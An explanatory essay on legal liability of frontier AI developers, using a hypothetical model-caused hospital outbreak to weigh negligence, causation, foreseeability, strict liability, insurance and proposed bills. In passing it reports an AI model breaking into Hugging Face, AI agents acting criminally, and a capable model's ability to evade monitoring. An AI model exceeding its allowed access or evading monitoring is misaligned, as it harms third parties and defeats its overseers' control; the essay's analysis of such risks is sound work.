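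The developer's lawyers would point out that the memo gave a numerical estimate of the risk of a kind of disaster and asked for "stronger containment", but did not identify a flaw or specify a design. A court cannot easily blame a company for omitting a precaution that nobody can describe. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, observes that lawyers have long struggled to build negligence claims against software developers because the standard of care is hard to define.

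But the families do not have to show that the team had found the flaw. A fire inspector who reports that a building's wiring is dangerous need not predict which socket will fail. Some precautions, such as restricting a model's network access, watching what it does and releasing it in stages, work against many failures at once. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Our developer could have done the same for hospitals, which might have found the weakness while few customers had the model.

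This defence is stronger when the warning is vaguer. Suppose the chief executive had received no memo, and the families' only evidence was a public letter saying that advanced AI might someday cause a catastrophe. The only precaution such a letter supports is to stop building advanced AI, and a judge would probably be reluctant to let jurors condemn a whole industry on that basis. Internal risk estimates that identify a model, a danger and a remedy are therefore much more useful to victims than famous predictions of catastrophe.

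### Whether heeding the warning would have helped

The developer might lose all of these arguments and still win on factual causation. Under the usual "but for" test, jurors imagine that the defendant had taken proper care, with everything else unchanged, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. If it probably would have, the defendant is not liable.

Suppose experts for both sides accepted the memo's estimate of 2 per cent. About 20 of every 1,000 such releases would then end in an outbreak. If the four months of containment work would have cut that to 5, it would have prevented 15 of the 20, so there is a 75 per cent chance that it would have prevented this one, and the families win on causation. If the work would have cut the number only to 12, the chance is 40 per cent and they lose, even though skipping the work was a terrible decision. Without other evidence about how the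 outbreak happened, the families need to show that the precaution would have more than halved the risk.

In medical cases, some states relax the requirement to prove that negligence probably caused the harm, and let patients recover for a lost chance of survival. A patient who lost a 40 per cent chance would then recover roughly 40 per cent of the damages. California's courts have rejected this approach even for patients. Japan's Supreme Court also relied on causation in 2022 when it cleared the government of liability for the Fukushima nuclear accident, reasoning that the measures the government could have ordered would probably not have prevented it.

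The families could avoid much of this arithmetic by arguing that the release itself was careless. The company would then point to its competitors in its defense.

### The rival's model

The chief executive had said that a competitor would launch within weeks. Her lawyers would argue that if she had waited, customers would have bought the competitor's equivalent model, one of them would have given it a similar job, and people would have died anyway. Executives' forecasts give this argument some support. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April 2026 that the company's new model with powerful hacking abilities was "not a special model", and that other companies would soon have equally capable ones.

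But the rival's model, though similarly capable, would not necessarily have had the same flaw. If it also carried a 2 per cent risk, and the two risks were independent, it would have had a 98 per cent chance of causing no such disaster. The company would have to show that the rival's model would have failed in the same way, perhaps because both companies used the same training methods. Arguing this would be awkward if the company also told jurors that nobody could have predicted the failure.

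If the company did manage to prove that the rival's model had an identical flaw, the law on multiple sufficient causes would become important. When two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down, neither caused the loss under the "but for" test, because the other would have done the same damage. Courts reject this result and generally treat each fire as a cause. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), Minnesota's supreme court would not let a railway escape liability for its fire on the ground that another fire had joined it.

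A rival's unreleased model helps the defence less than the second fire does, because it is more like a fire that would have reached the house a week after the house burned. Such a fire did not cause the loss, but it can affect the amount of damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a New Hampshire bridge, grabbed an electric wire and died of the shock. The court said that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the power company should pay little or nothing for the loss of his future. Our developer would struggle to use this rule, because an outbreak some weeks later would have infected different patients.

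The argument about rivals is a greater threat to negligence claims when a criminal is involved, because a determined attacker can switch tools. According to OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge shooter complained about ChatGPT's new model after a run of safety messages and said she would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent, IT之家 reports. After the Florida State shooting, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had given facts available "broadly across public sources on the internet", according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*.

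If an attacker could have had the same help from another company on the same day, a judge who applied the "but for" test strictly might end the case. Victims would need evidence that the defendant's model made a real difference, for instance that it was quicker or solved a problem on which the attacker had been stuck. A less strict judge might worry that the strict test would let every company excuse itself by pointing to the others, an absurdity much like that of the two fires. A court could take either view, but the excuse would be weaker if the competitors' models were safer.

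### Missing records and unexplained failures

Proving causation also depends on records the company controls. Updates and retraining can make it hard to establish which version of a system caused an injury, as the law firm Hogan Lovells warns, so version histories and audit trails may decide the dispute. Suppose our developer replaced the model a week after the outbreak and deleted both the old version and its logs. A judge could tell jurors that they may assume the deleted material would have hurt the company's case. In federal court, however, a judge can give this instruction about lost electronic records only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

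Records that were never made are a separate problem. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool while nobody was watching. The hotel had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in the absence of one. California's supreme court made the hotel prove that its failings had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have seen what happened. The outbreak victims' families could make the same argument about missing monitoring software, which would have recorded the outbreak as well as helped to stop it.

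A developer can permanently lose this evidence by publishing its model for anyone to download, because it can log what users do only when the model runs on its own servers. Ramakrishnan worries that causation rules therefore reward the riskier form of release. But under negligence law, at least, the choice to publish the model can itself count against the company.

Sometimes nobody can reconstruct what happened. Calabresi's rule is one way in which courts have helped victims here, and Ramakrishnan collects several others:

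- **Warnings.** Victims of a missing warning can rarely prove that they would have obeyed it, so many courts presume that they would have.
- **Rescue.** In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain made no attempt to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The shipowner had to pay full damages, though nobody could show that a search would have found him.
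- **Asbestos.** Workers who had breathed fibres from many companies' products could not show whose fibres caused their cancer. Courts drastically loosened the rules on proof so that the workers could recover.
- **DES.** Women injured by this drug, which their mothers had taken during pregnancy, could not identify the manufacturer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California let them collect from the makers according to market share.

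The DES rule would probably not fit AI. If investigators knew only that one of four companies' models had written the hospital program, dividing the damages by market share would treat the models as interchangeable, as the DES pills were, and a careful developer could reasonably object. The asbestos cases are a better match where several known models each contributed to an attack.

This leniency depends on clear carelessness, and the Restatement adds that courts are most willing to extend it to plaintiffs who have gathered all the evidence they reasonably could. If jurors thought the chief executive's decision was a close call, the families could not count on much leniency. The developer's success on causation would therefore depend mostly on the argument over whether she had been careless.

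### The cost of open-ended liability

The last defence, aimed at judges and legislators rather than jurors, is that liability could harm the industry. Ball calls software the main driver of American growth over the past two decades and warns that tort liability could bring its dynamism "to a dramatic halt". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who criticised Conway's ruling, fears that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though he offers this as one possible outcome.

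These are predictions, and the best historical evidence comes from vaccines, whose makers left the market as lawsuits mounted. Congress shielded them from most suits in 1986, and research by the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, quoted by Ramakrishnan, found that vaccine research then flourished and prices partly stabilised. Congress also set up a fund to pay people injured by vaccines, so the example supports replacing lawsuits with another form of compensation but gives little support for leaving victims with neither.

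Liability could also make models less useful without driving anyone out of business. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a question about the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm himself, it would train the model to refuse far too often, leaving people with ordinary questions without help. Negligence law is meant to avoid this by penalising only unjustified answers. Ramakrishnan accepts that mistaken verdicts and legal bills would still make companies too cautious, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early.

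California courts have a recent precedent for finding no duty of care even when harm is foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman caught COVID-19 from her husband, who had allegedly been infected at work because of his employer's carelessness. The state's supreme court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but held that employers owed no duty to workers' households, because the potential number of claims was enormous and the burden would fall on the whole community. A frontier AI developer could argue that it owes no duty for the same reason, since its model might injure millions of people.

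The comparison is imperfect. Almost every employer in California faced claims like Kuciemba's, and even careful ones could not keep the virus out, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each decides for itself when to release one. New technology has not usually needed an exemption, either. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, points out that courts adapted tort law to cars and later to cyberspace without replacing it, and sees no reason to expect AI to be different.

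Insurance may matter more than either precedent. A company that can buy cover at a predictable price can treat lawsuits as a cost of business. Ramakrishnan suspects that such cover will be difficult to get for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the ways people might misuse them. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that the availability of insurance will help determine how much liability it is reasonable to impose. To cover a loss as large as the hospital disaster or larger, an insurer would have to set a price without any claims history, using estimates much like the one the chief executive dismissed.

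## The case for replacing negligence with stricter rules

Some lawyers and campaigners think liability should not depend on whether the chief executive was careless. They argue that the company holds most of the evidence of carelessness, and that a company that can lose only what it owns has too little reason to prevent a loss many times larger.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, emphasises the complaint about evidence in its campaign paper *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden" because a few companies keep their design, training and safety choices to themselves. "Impossible" overstates it, since a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, which is how the families of the dead hospital patients would obtain the memo. But sometimes the company does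 not know what happened either. According to Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own model had broken into Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

The complaint about money is known as the judgment-proof problem, because a defendant is "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay what it owes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives a sense of scale. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion in damage, and one estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States is $16 trillion. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and runs a 2 per cent risk of a disaster, which some precaution would cut to 1 per cent. Even if courts always made it pay in full, its reason to act would stop growing once the harm exceeded its assets:

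| Size of the harm | Value of the precaution to society | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| $16 trillion | $160 billion | $1 billion |

An executive who cared only about the company's money would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion on this precaution, even to guard against a $2 trillion harm. Such a company could easily pay the roughly $5.2 billion for the hospital deaths, so in that case the argument for a stricter rule has to rest on the evidence.

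### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. They reserve it for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and put others at serious risk even when done carefully. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, thinks frontier AI fits, because its developers say their models are getting better at hacking and their safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a hearing in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

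The rule would make the families' case much simpler because they would only have to prove that the model caused the deaths. Nobody would need to decide whether the 2 per cent figure was guesswork, or whether four months of containment work would have more than halved the risk. The chief executive's dismissal of the memo would not affect compensation, but it would matter if the families also sought punitive damages.

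Courts might not adopt the rule on their own. A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and Ryan Calo's doubt that judges would apply that label to a useful technology seems well founded. Millions of people use AI models every day, but very few companies train the most powerful ones, so much depends on whether the judge considers the use of AI or the training of those models. Porcaro also concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm and not financial loss or stolen data. That limit would not affect the families, but it could prevent the pharmacy that lost a month's sales from recovering.

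Strict liability does not by itself change the limit on what a company can lose, and it can weaken the company's incentive to spend on safety. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets would buy a $50 million safety programme under negligence, because a careful developer escapes liability. Under strict liability, it would be liable for a catastrophe whichever programme it bought, so it would choose a $10 million programme, which comes to $60 million with the expected loss included, against $75 million for the better one.

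### Paying for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who is the main developer of the strict liability proposal, would deal with the limit by making companies pay earlier. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes punitive damages for harms that could have been far worse. In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagined a developer whose new system had one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths, and a much smaller chance, one in a million, of causing human extinction. Nobody could collect full compensation for either outcome. But if the system caused a smaller disaster, jurors could add damages for the larger ones the developer had risked.

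A one in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at a round $10 million per life. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion. The company would pay only if a smaller disaster happened. If the chance of that was 2 per cent, as in the memo, the award would have to be fifty times the expected harm for the company to face the full risk in advance. A company with $100 billion could pay the resulting $50 billion for the million deaths, but not the $4 trillion for extinction. On these figures the method works for a disaster that kills a million people but not for extinction, unless smaller accidents are much more common.

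It also conflicts with current law. Judges allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, and the Constitution limits their size relative to compensation. A legislature could change the first rule but not the second. The $50 billion award would be almost ten times the $5.2 billion owed for the hospital deaths, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards become constitutionally doubtful at around that ratio.

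Weil would also require AI companies to carry insurance. He understands that policies now tend to stop at around $10 billion, and he would treat any risk above the limit as uninsurable until a company proved it could buy more cover. By February 2026, he wanted the required cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). The most practical part of the scheme may be that insurers would have their own reason to read the safety team's memos, because they would have to set a premium.

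A dismissed warning would matter a good deal, but only for the punishment. Jurors would have to decide how high the developer should have estimated the risk to be when it released the model, and they would naturally start with its own estimates. The way the model failed might also tell them something, but Weil cautions against reading too much into that. He does not expect jurors to be precise, and he thinks the incentive would still work if their estimates were not consistently too high or too low.

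In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also admits that companies might work hard to prevent the small accidents that trigger these awards while doing little to prevent the catastrophe. A developer could, for instance, block the clumsy failures that end up in court but do nothing about a more capable model's ability to evade monitoring. He proposes reserving the heaviest damages for accidents whose prevention would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Someone would have to judge that connection from a single accident, and experts would surely disagree.

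### A model bill

Weil would start with the courts, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a draft for state legislatures. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer would be strictly liable if its models killed 100 people, seriously injured 500 or destroyed more than $1 billion of property within twelve months, or if one significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The hospital outbreak would easily qualify. Victims could sue directly even if the terms of service required arbitration, and the customer who ran the billing job would not be liable under the act.

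The definition of "developer" also covers any person who controls the company through day-to-day managerial authority over the training, evaluation or release of models. It excludes passive investors and board members without that authority. The drafters may have been thinking of parent companies, but the definition seems to cover a chief executive who approves releases. If so, she would personally owe compensation whether or not she was at fault. If the same disaster followed, a chief executive who granted the four-month delay would be as liable as one who refused it.

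For five years, developers that publish a model for anyone to download would be strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from it. Foreseeability would matter again in these cases, so an internal warning about that kind of harm would help victims' claims.

The bill does not require insurance, so it does not solve the judgment-proof problem. It also treats similar disasters very differently. If a model helped someone kill 99 people with a pathogen, their families could be left with an ordinary negligence claim, but if 100 people died, none of the families would have to prove fault.

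A less drastic option is to treat models as products, as in the companion bill described in the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). In Congress, the closest proposal to strict liability is Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which in October 2026 was a discussion draft, not yet a bill. It would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

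Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would keep liability based on fault. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes both criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents. The memo would remain central under this approach because it requested such a limit.

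### Making rivals pay

Friedman, a law student when he published his proposal, would leave the test for liability alone. But if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on state guaranty associations, through which solvent insurance companies pay the claims of one that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

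Suppose a developer with $100 billion caused $2 trillion of harm, and its competitors owned $900 billion between them. If the competitors were also liable, victims could collect up to $1 trillion instead of $100 billion. Collecting all of it would cover only half the harm and would bankrupt the whole industry.

Competitors that might have to pay for one another's mistakes would have reason to demand audits, share safety tools and object to a reckless launch before a disaster happened. Friedman would exempt such cooperation from antitrust law if necessary. The rival whose launch our chief executive feared would then want to know what was in her memo.

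A company might take more risks if others will pay for them. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. He worries that this could destroy a company close to an important safety breakthrough, and discusses exceptions and repayable loans. Exceptions would weaken the rule where it matters most, since any failing developer would claim to be too useful to lose.

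Computing power and revenue are also poor measures of care, since two developers of the same size would pay the same share even if only one listened to its safety team. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme depends on the underlying law, because there is no residual bill until a court has found somebody liable. If most negligence claims failed, the scheme would rarely apply.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

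Most of these proposals depend on victims who are willing to sue, although the Future of Life Institute's bill would let a state attorney general seek penalties. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI after the July 2026 break-in but formed a partnership with it to repair the damage. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026), a research fellow and former lawyer, considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Slabe argues that the AI agents' conduct would have been criminal if a human had done it, but that no offence directly covers it.

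The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating an AI system like an employee. A company would then be criminally responsible for what the system did for the company's benefit, as companies in the United States already are for their employees' conduct. Most crimes require a guilty mind, and Diamantis would let courts infer one for the company from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to prove. He also thinks the quality of the company's safeguards should have some bearing on its guilt, which it would not under this proposal.

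His alternative borrows from a 2023 British statute under which a large organisation commits an offence if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. For AI, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant had developed and deployed a system, even if only internally, and that the system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

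Slabe describes this as negligence with the burden of proof reversed. He rejects strict liability here because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. Strict liability would also discourage useful work, since AI has many more benefits than, say, transporting nuclear waste.

A dismissed warning would matter more under this offence than under any other rule here, because the developer would have to explain why rejecting the warning was consistent with due diligence. A developer that had never asked for a risk estimate would also struggle, without records, to prove that it had been careful. Ordinary negligence law gives executives some reason not to ask for such estimates, and this offence would remove most of that reason.

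A corporate criminal offence would not settle what counts as reasonable, so the arguments about industry practice and uncertain forecasts would all return. The company's assets would still limit any fine, although a court could also order it to withdraw a model or accept a supervised compliance programme. Because the defendant would be the company, prosecutors would need some other law to convict the chief executive. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

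### Protection from lawsuits

Others would reduce developers' liability instead. Dean Ball, the AI policy writer who warned about tort law's effect on software, proposed in 2025 that the government license private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. The government could withdraw a certifier's licence, which is the main safeguard against certifiers competing to be lenient. California's SB 813, introduced the same year, would have given certified developers a defence in injury suits, but it stalled in the state senate.

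Protection of this kind could make the memo irrelevant. If a valid certificate were a complete defence, the families would lose even with proof that the chief executive had ignored her own staff, unless her decision broke a condition of the certificate. The safety team would have to take its warning to the certifier before release. Ball's version might not help our developer, however, because the customer was only doing its billing and misused nothing.

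The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), as introduced in February 2026, would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarising its risk assessments. The developer would write the protocol itself and would not need an outside certificate. The protocol need contain only high-level summaries, and parts of it may be redacted.

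Critical harm means at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It includes harm an AI system causes by acting without meaningful human intervention, if a human would be committing a crime by doing the same thing. The hospital outbreak probably qualifies. If so, the families would have to prove recklessness, which the bill does not define. The chief executive's sincere belief that the figure was guesswork is a weak defense against negligence, but it could be a complete defense against recklessness.

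The threshold in the Illinois bill has the opposite effect of the Future of Life Institute's bill, because victims of a smaller accident could still sue for negligence but victims of a catastrophe could not. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

The federal government has taken conflicting positions on developer liability. Under one administration policy framework, as The Fulcrum summarises it, developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). The same month, *Senate AI bill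 would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If the final text also displaced state negligence law, the hospital families would have a claim only if Congress let private citizens enforce the new duty.

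## When a rare harm counts as foreseeable

Unless a legislature adopts one of these stricter rules, the hospital families have to show that the disaster was foreseeable. A harm can be foreseeable in law without being probable, which weakens the argument the chief executive's lawyers would make, that her own safety team put the chance of such a disaster at only 2 per cent. Judges worked out how improbable a foreseeable harm can be mostly in cases about cricket balls and spilled oil.

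### Duty, breach and scope of liability

Foreseeability can come up three times in one negligence case. Some judges, such as Minnesota's, use it to decide whether the defendant owed the victim any duty. Jurors use it to decide whether the defendant was careless. It also limits the harms for which a careless defendant has to pay, a limit lawyers traditionally call proximate cause. The Restatement (Third) of Torts takes foreseeability out of the duty question and renames the limit "scope of liability", as Steenson (2023) explains. Its tests are these:

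| Element | Test in the Restatement (Third) | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care | Judge |
| Breach | Weigh the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions | Jury, unless no reasonable person could disagree |
| Scope of liability | The defendant pays only for physical harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless | Jury, with the same exception |

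A Nebraska case shows why it matters whether a judge or a jury decides what is foreseeable. A stranger walked past the office of an elementary school and sexually assaulted a five-year-old in a restroom. Three teachers had noticed him in the hallway, and one thought he looked out of place. The trial judge ended the family's suit because earlier crimes near the school, most of them nonviolent, were too unlike this one to have put the school on notice. The state's supreme court reversed in *A.W. v. Lancaster County School District 0001* (2010). Justice Gerrard reasoned that deciding what is foreseeable takes common sense, not legal training, so jurors should ask what the staff knew and when. In the hospital case, the memo shows both. The Nebraska Supreme Court (2017) later confirmed that judges can still end a case if no reasonable person could find the harm foreseeable.

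Under the scope of liability test, a hunter who hands his loaded shotgun to a child does not have to pay if she drops it on her foot and breaks a toe, because he was careless only in risking that she would shoot someone. Iowa's supreme court adopted this test in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A couple had left the parts of a dismantled trampoline in their yard, about 38 feet from a gravel road. Weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and rolled his car. The lower courts thought the accident too unforeseeable for a trial, but the supreme court sent the case back for one.

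### Risks that a reasonable person may ignore

A risk can be foreseeable and still so small that a reasonable person would do nothing about it. The classic authority is *Bolton v Stone* (1951). In August 1947 Bessie Stone was standing in the road outside her house in Cheetham Hill, Manchester, when a cricket ball hit her. It had travelled almost 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. Cricket had been played at the ground since about 1864, and the evidence suggested that about six balls had reached the road in 38 years.

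The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the club had not been negligent. Lord Porter accepted that everyone knew a ball might be hit out of the ground, since batsmen try to do that. But he required injury to be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it. He observed that if any conceivable accident were enough, nobody could safely drive a car.

Sympathy for the club may partly explain the decision. *Six and out?*, written fifty years later, points out that the club, unusually, had no liability insurance and that people at the time cared a great deal about cricket. The decision has lasted, though. After a lower court tried to distinguish it in a recent case, the English High Court reaffirmed it in November 2020, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021).

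A frontier AI developer is in a much weaker position than the club. A ball reached the road about once every six years, and most such balls would hit nobody. On the memo's figure, about one in fifty releases like this one would cause a deadly outbreak. That is rarer than a stray ball, but each outbreak would kill many people. Lord Reid, another of the judges in *Bolton*, said that the seriousness of the consequences counts as well as their likelihood.

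The *Wagon Mound* cases show how negligence law treats a small risk that is cheap to remove. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour while refuelling. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, sparks lit some cotton waste floating in it, and the fire damaged the wharf and two ships moored there. The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, reached opposite results in two suits over the fire.

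The wharf's owner sued first, in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961). The trial judge had found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. That would not have been a defence under an older English rule from *Re Polemis* (1921). In that case, a falling board struck a spark in a ship's hold, which ignited petrol vapour and burned the ship. The people responsible had to pay for all the damage because the fire was a direct result of carelessness. The wharf's owner relied on the same rule because the oil had also fouled its slipways, and that damage was slight but foreseeable.

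Viscount Simonds, writing for the court, rejected the *Polemis* rule as unjust. He held that a careless person is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. He rejected hindsight as the test because "after the event even a fool is wise". The wharf's owner lost its negligence claim.

The owners of the two ships then sued and won, on different findings of fact, in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966). The Wagon Mound's engineer ought to have known that this oil could catch fire on water, though only in very exceptional circumstances, and probably ought to have known that such fires had happened before. The court held that a reasonable person does not dismiss even so small a risk when it is "so easy to prevent" (quoted in e-lawresources, *The Wagon Mound No.2*). Stopping the spill would also have saved money, and the spill was an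 offence.

The evidence changed partly because different parties were suing. The men welding beside the oil worked for the wharf's owner, so proving that a fire was foreseeable would also have proved the owner's own carelessness, which was then a complete defence in New South Wales. The ship owners could argue that the fire was foreseeable without that risk.

The hospital developer has a much weaker defence on knowledge than the ship's engineer, because its chief executive had received a written warning of the risk. It has a stronger one on cost, because a $300 million delay is a far greater burden than closing a valve. The families could therefore rely on the second *Wagon Mound* case most confidently for inexpensive precautions, such as keeping the model off hospital networks until the team had finished its work.

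Australia's highest court later put the point in general terms in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). An inexperienced water-skier took a "deep water" sign to mean that the water in front of it was deep, fell in the shallows and was left quadriplegic. The court upheld a jury's verdict for him by four to one. Justice Mason separated two questions that the court in *Bolton* had treated as one. A risk is foreseeable if it is "not far-fetched or fanciful", even if it is extremely unlikely. Jurors must then ask how a reasonable person would respond, weighing the size and probability of the danger against the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of reducing it, and against the defendant's other responsibilities.

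Under this approach almost any risk that a safety team has written down will count as foreseeable, so the main dispute will be over the weighing, which can be very close. The same council won a later case about a swimmer who had dived into shallow water. *Notes on Vairy, Mulligan, Eddy* reports that the trial judge found for the swimmer, an appeal court reversed by two to one, and the High Court agreed with the appeal court by four to three. In total, six judges sided with the council and five with the swimmer. New South Wales had meanwhile raised the threshold by statute in 2002, so that people there need only take precautions against risks that are "not insignificant". A 2 per cent chance of hundreds of deaths would surely pass that test.

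### The Hand formula

American lawyers usually express this weighing as the Hand formula, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a crowded pier in New York Harbor with five other barges tied outside her. Men from a tug adjusted her lines badly, and all six barges drifted off. A tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*, and she sank. Two tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because the man who looked after her had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

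The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was also at fault and should bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the care an owner must take depends on three things: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that careless work was to be expected because barges were constantly moving in the harbour in a wartime rush. But he also accepted that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left open what it should have done at night. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

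The formula can require precautions against very unlikely disasters. Suppose a safety measure would cost a frontier AI developer $200 million and would remove the risk of a disaster that does $500 billion of damage. Dividing the cost by the damage gives 0.0004, so the formula requires the measure once the disaster's probability exceeds 1 in 2,500.

Now suppose that one expert puts the probability at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. An executive who cannot tell which of them is right could give each figure a weight. If *w* is the weight on the higher figure, the measure is required when

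*w* × 1/100 + (1 − *w*) × 1/100,000 > 1/2,500

This means *w* must exceed 0.039, or about 4 per cent. To refuse the measure, the executive would have to be about 96 per cent sure that the more worried expert was wrong. If the measure only halves the risk, its expected benefit is halved, so the probability must exceed 1 in 1,250 and *w* must exceed about 8 per cent.

The disagreement matters only for some precautions. On the less worried expert's figure the expected damage is $5 million, so any measure that removes the risk for less than that is required whoever is right. On the other expert's figure it is $5 billion, and neither of them would justify spending more than that. Between the two amounts, the answer depends on whom one believes, and also on how one combines their views:

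| Probability used | Expected damage | Is the $200 million measure required? |
|---|---|---|
| Worried expert, 1 in 100 | $5 billion | Yes |
| Ordinary average of the two, about 1 in 200 | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the two, about 1 in 3,200 | $158 million | No |
| Unworried expert, 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | No |

Some forecasters prefer a geometric mean (here, the square root of the two figures multiplied together) because one extreme figure does not dominate it. The company's expert witness would surely favor it too, since it is lower than the simple average. The victims' expert would reply that if either forecaster might be right, the expected damage must be the weighted average of the damage each forecast implies.

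The formula also has to count every foreseeable harm, not only the one that happened. The four hundred hospital deaths alone gave an expected loss of $104 million, while the delay would have cost $300 million. But suppose the same flaw had also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a nationwide failure costing $2 trillion. That would raise the expected loss by $200 million to $304 million, just enough to make the release careless. The families could then recover damages, because hospital deaths were among the harms that made the release careless.

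### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Hand did not believe anyone could do these sums. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) he wrote that probability might in theory be estimated from statistics, but that none are ever available. He called attempts to quantify the factors "illusory" and thought them useful, if at all, only for showing which factor mattered most in a given case. Courts have mostly avoided such calculations, and jurors seldom hear a formula.

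The probability of harm is harder to estimate for frontier AI because nobody has a record of a thousand releases from which to calculate how often a model escapes, whereas a cricket club can count the balls hit out of its ground. Comparing the probability with a threshold avoids part of this difficulty, since the executive need not know the probability, only whether it is reasonable to be 96 per cent sure that the worried expert is wrong.

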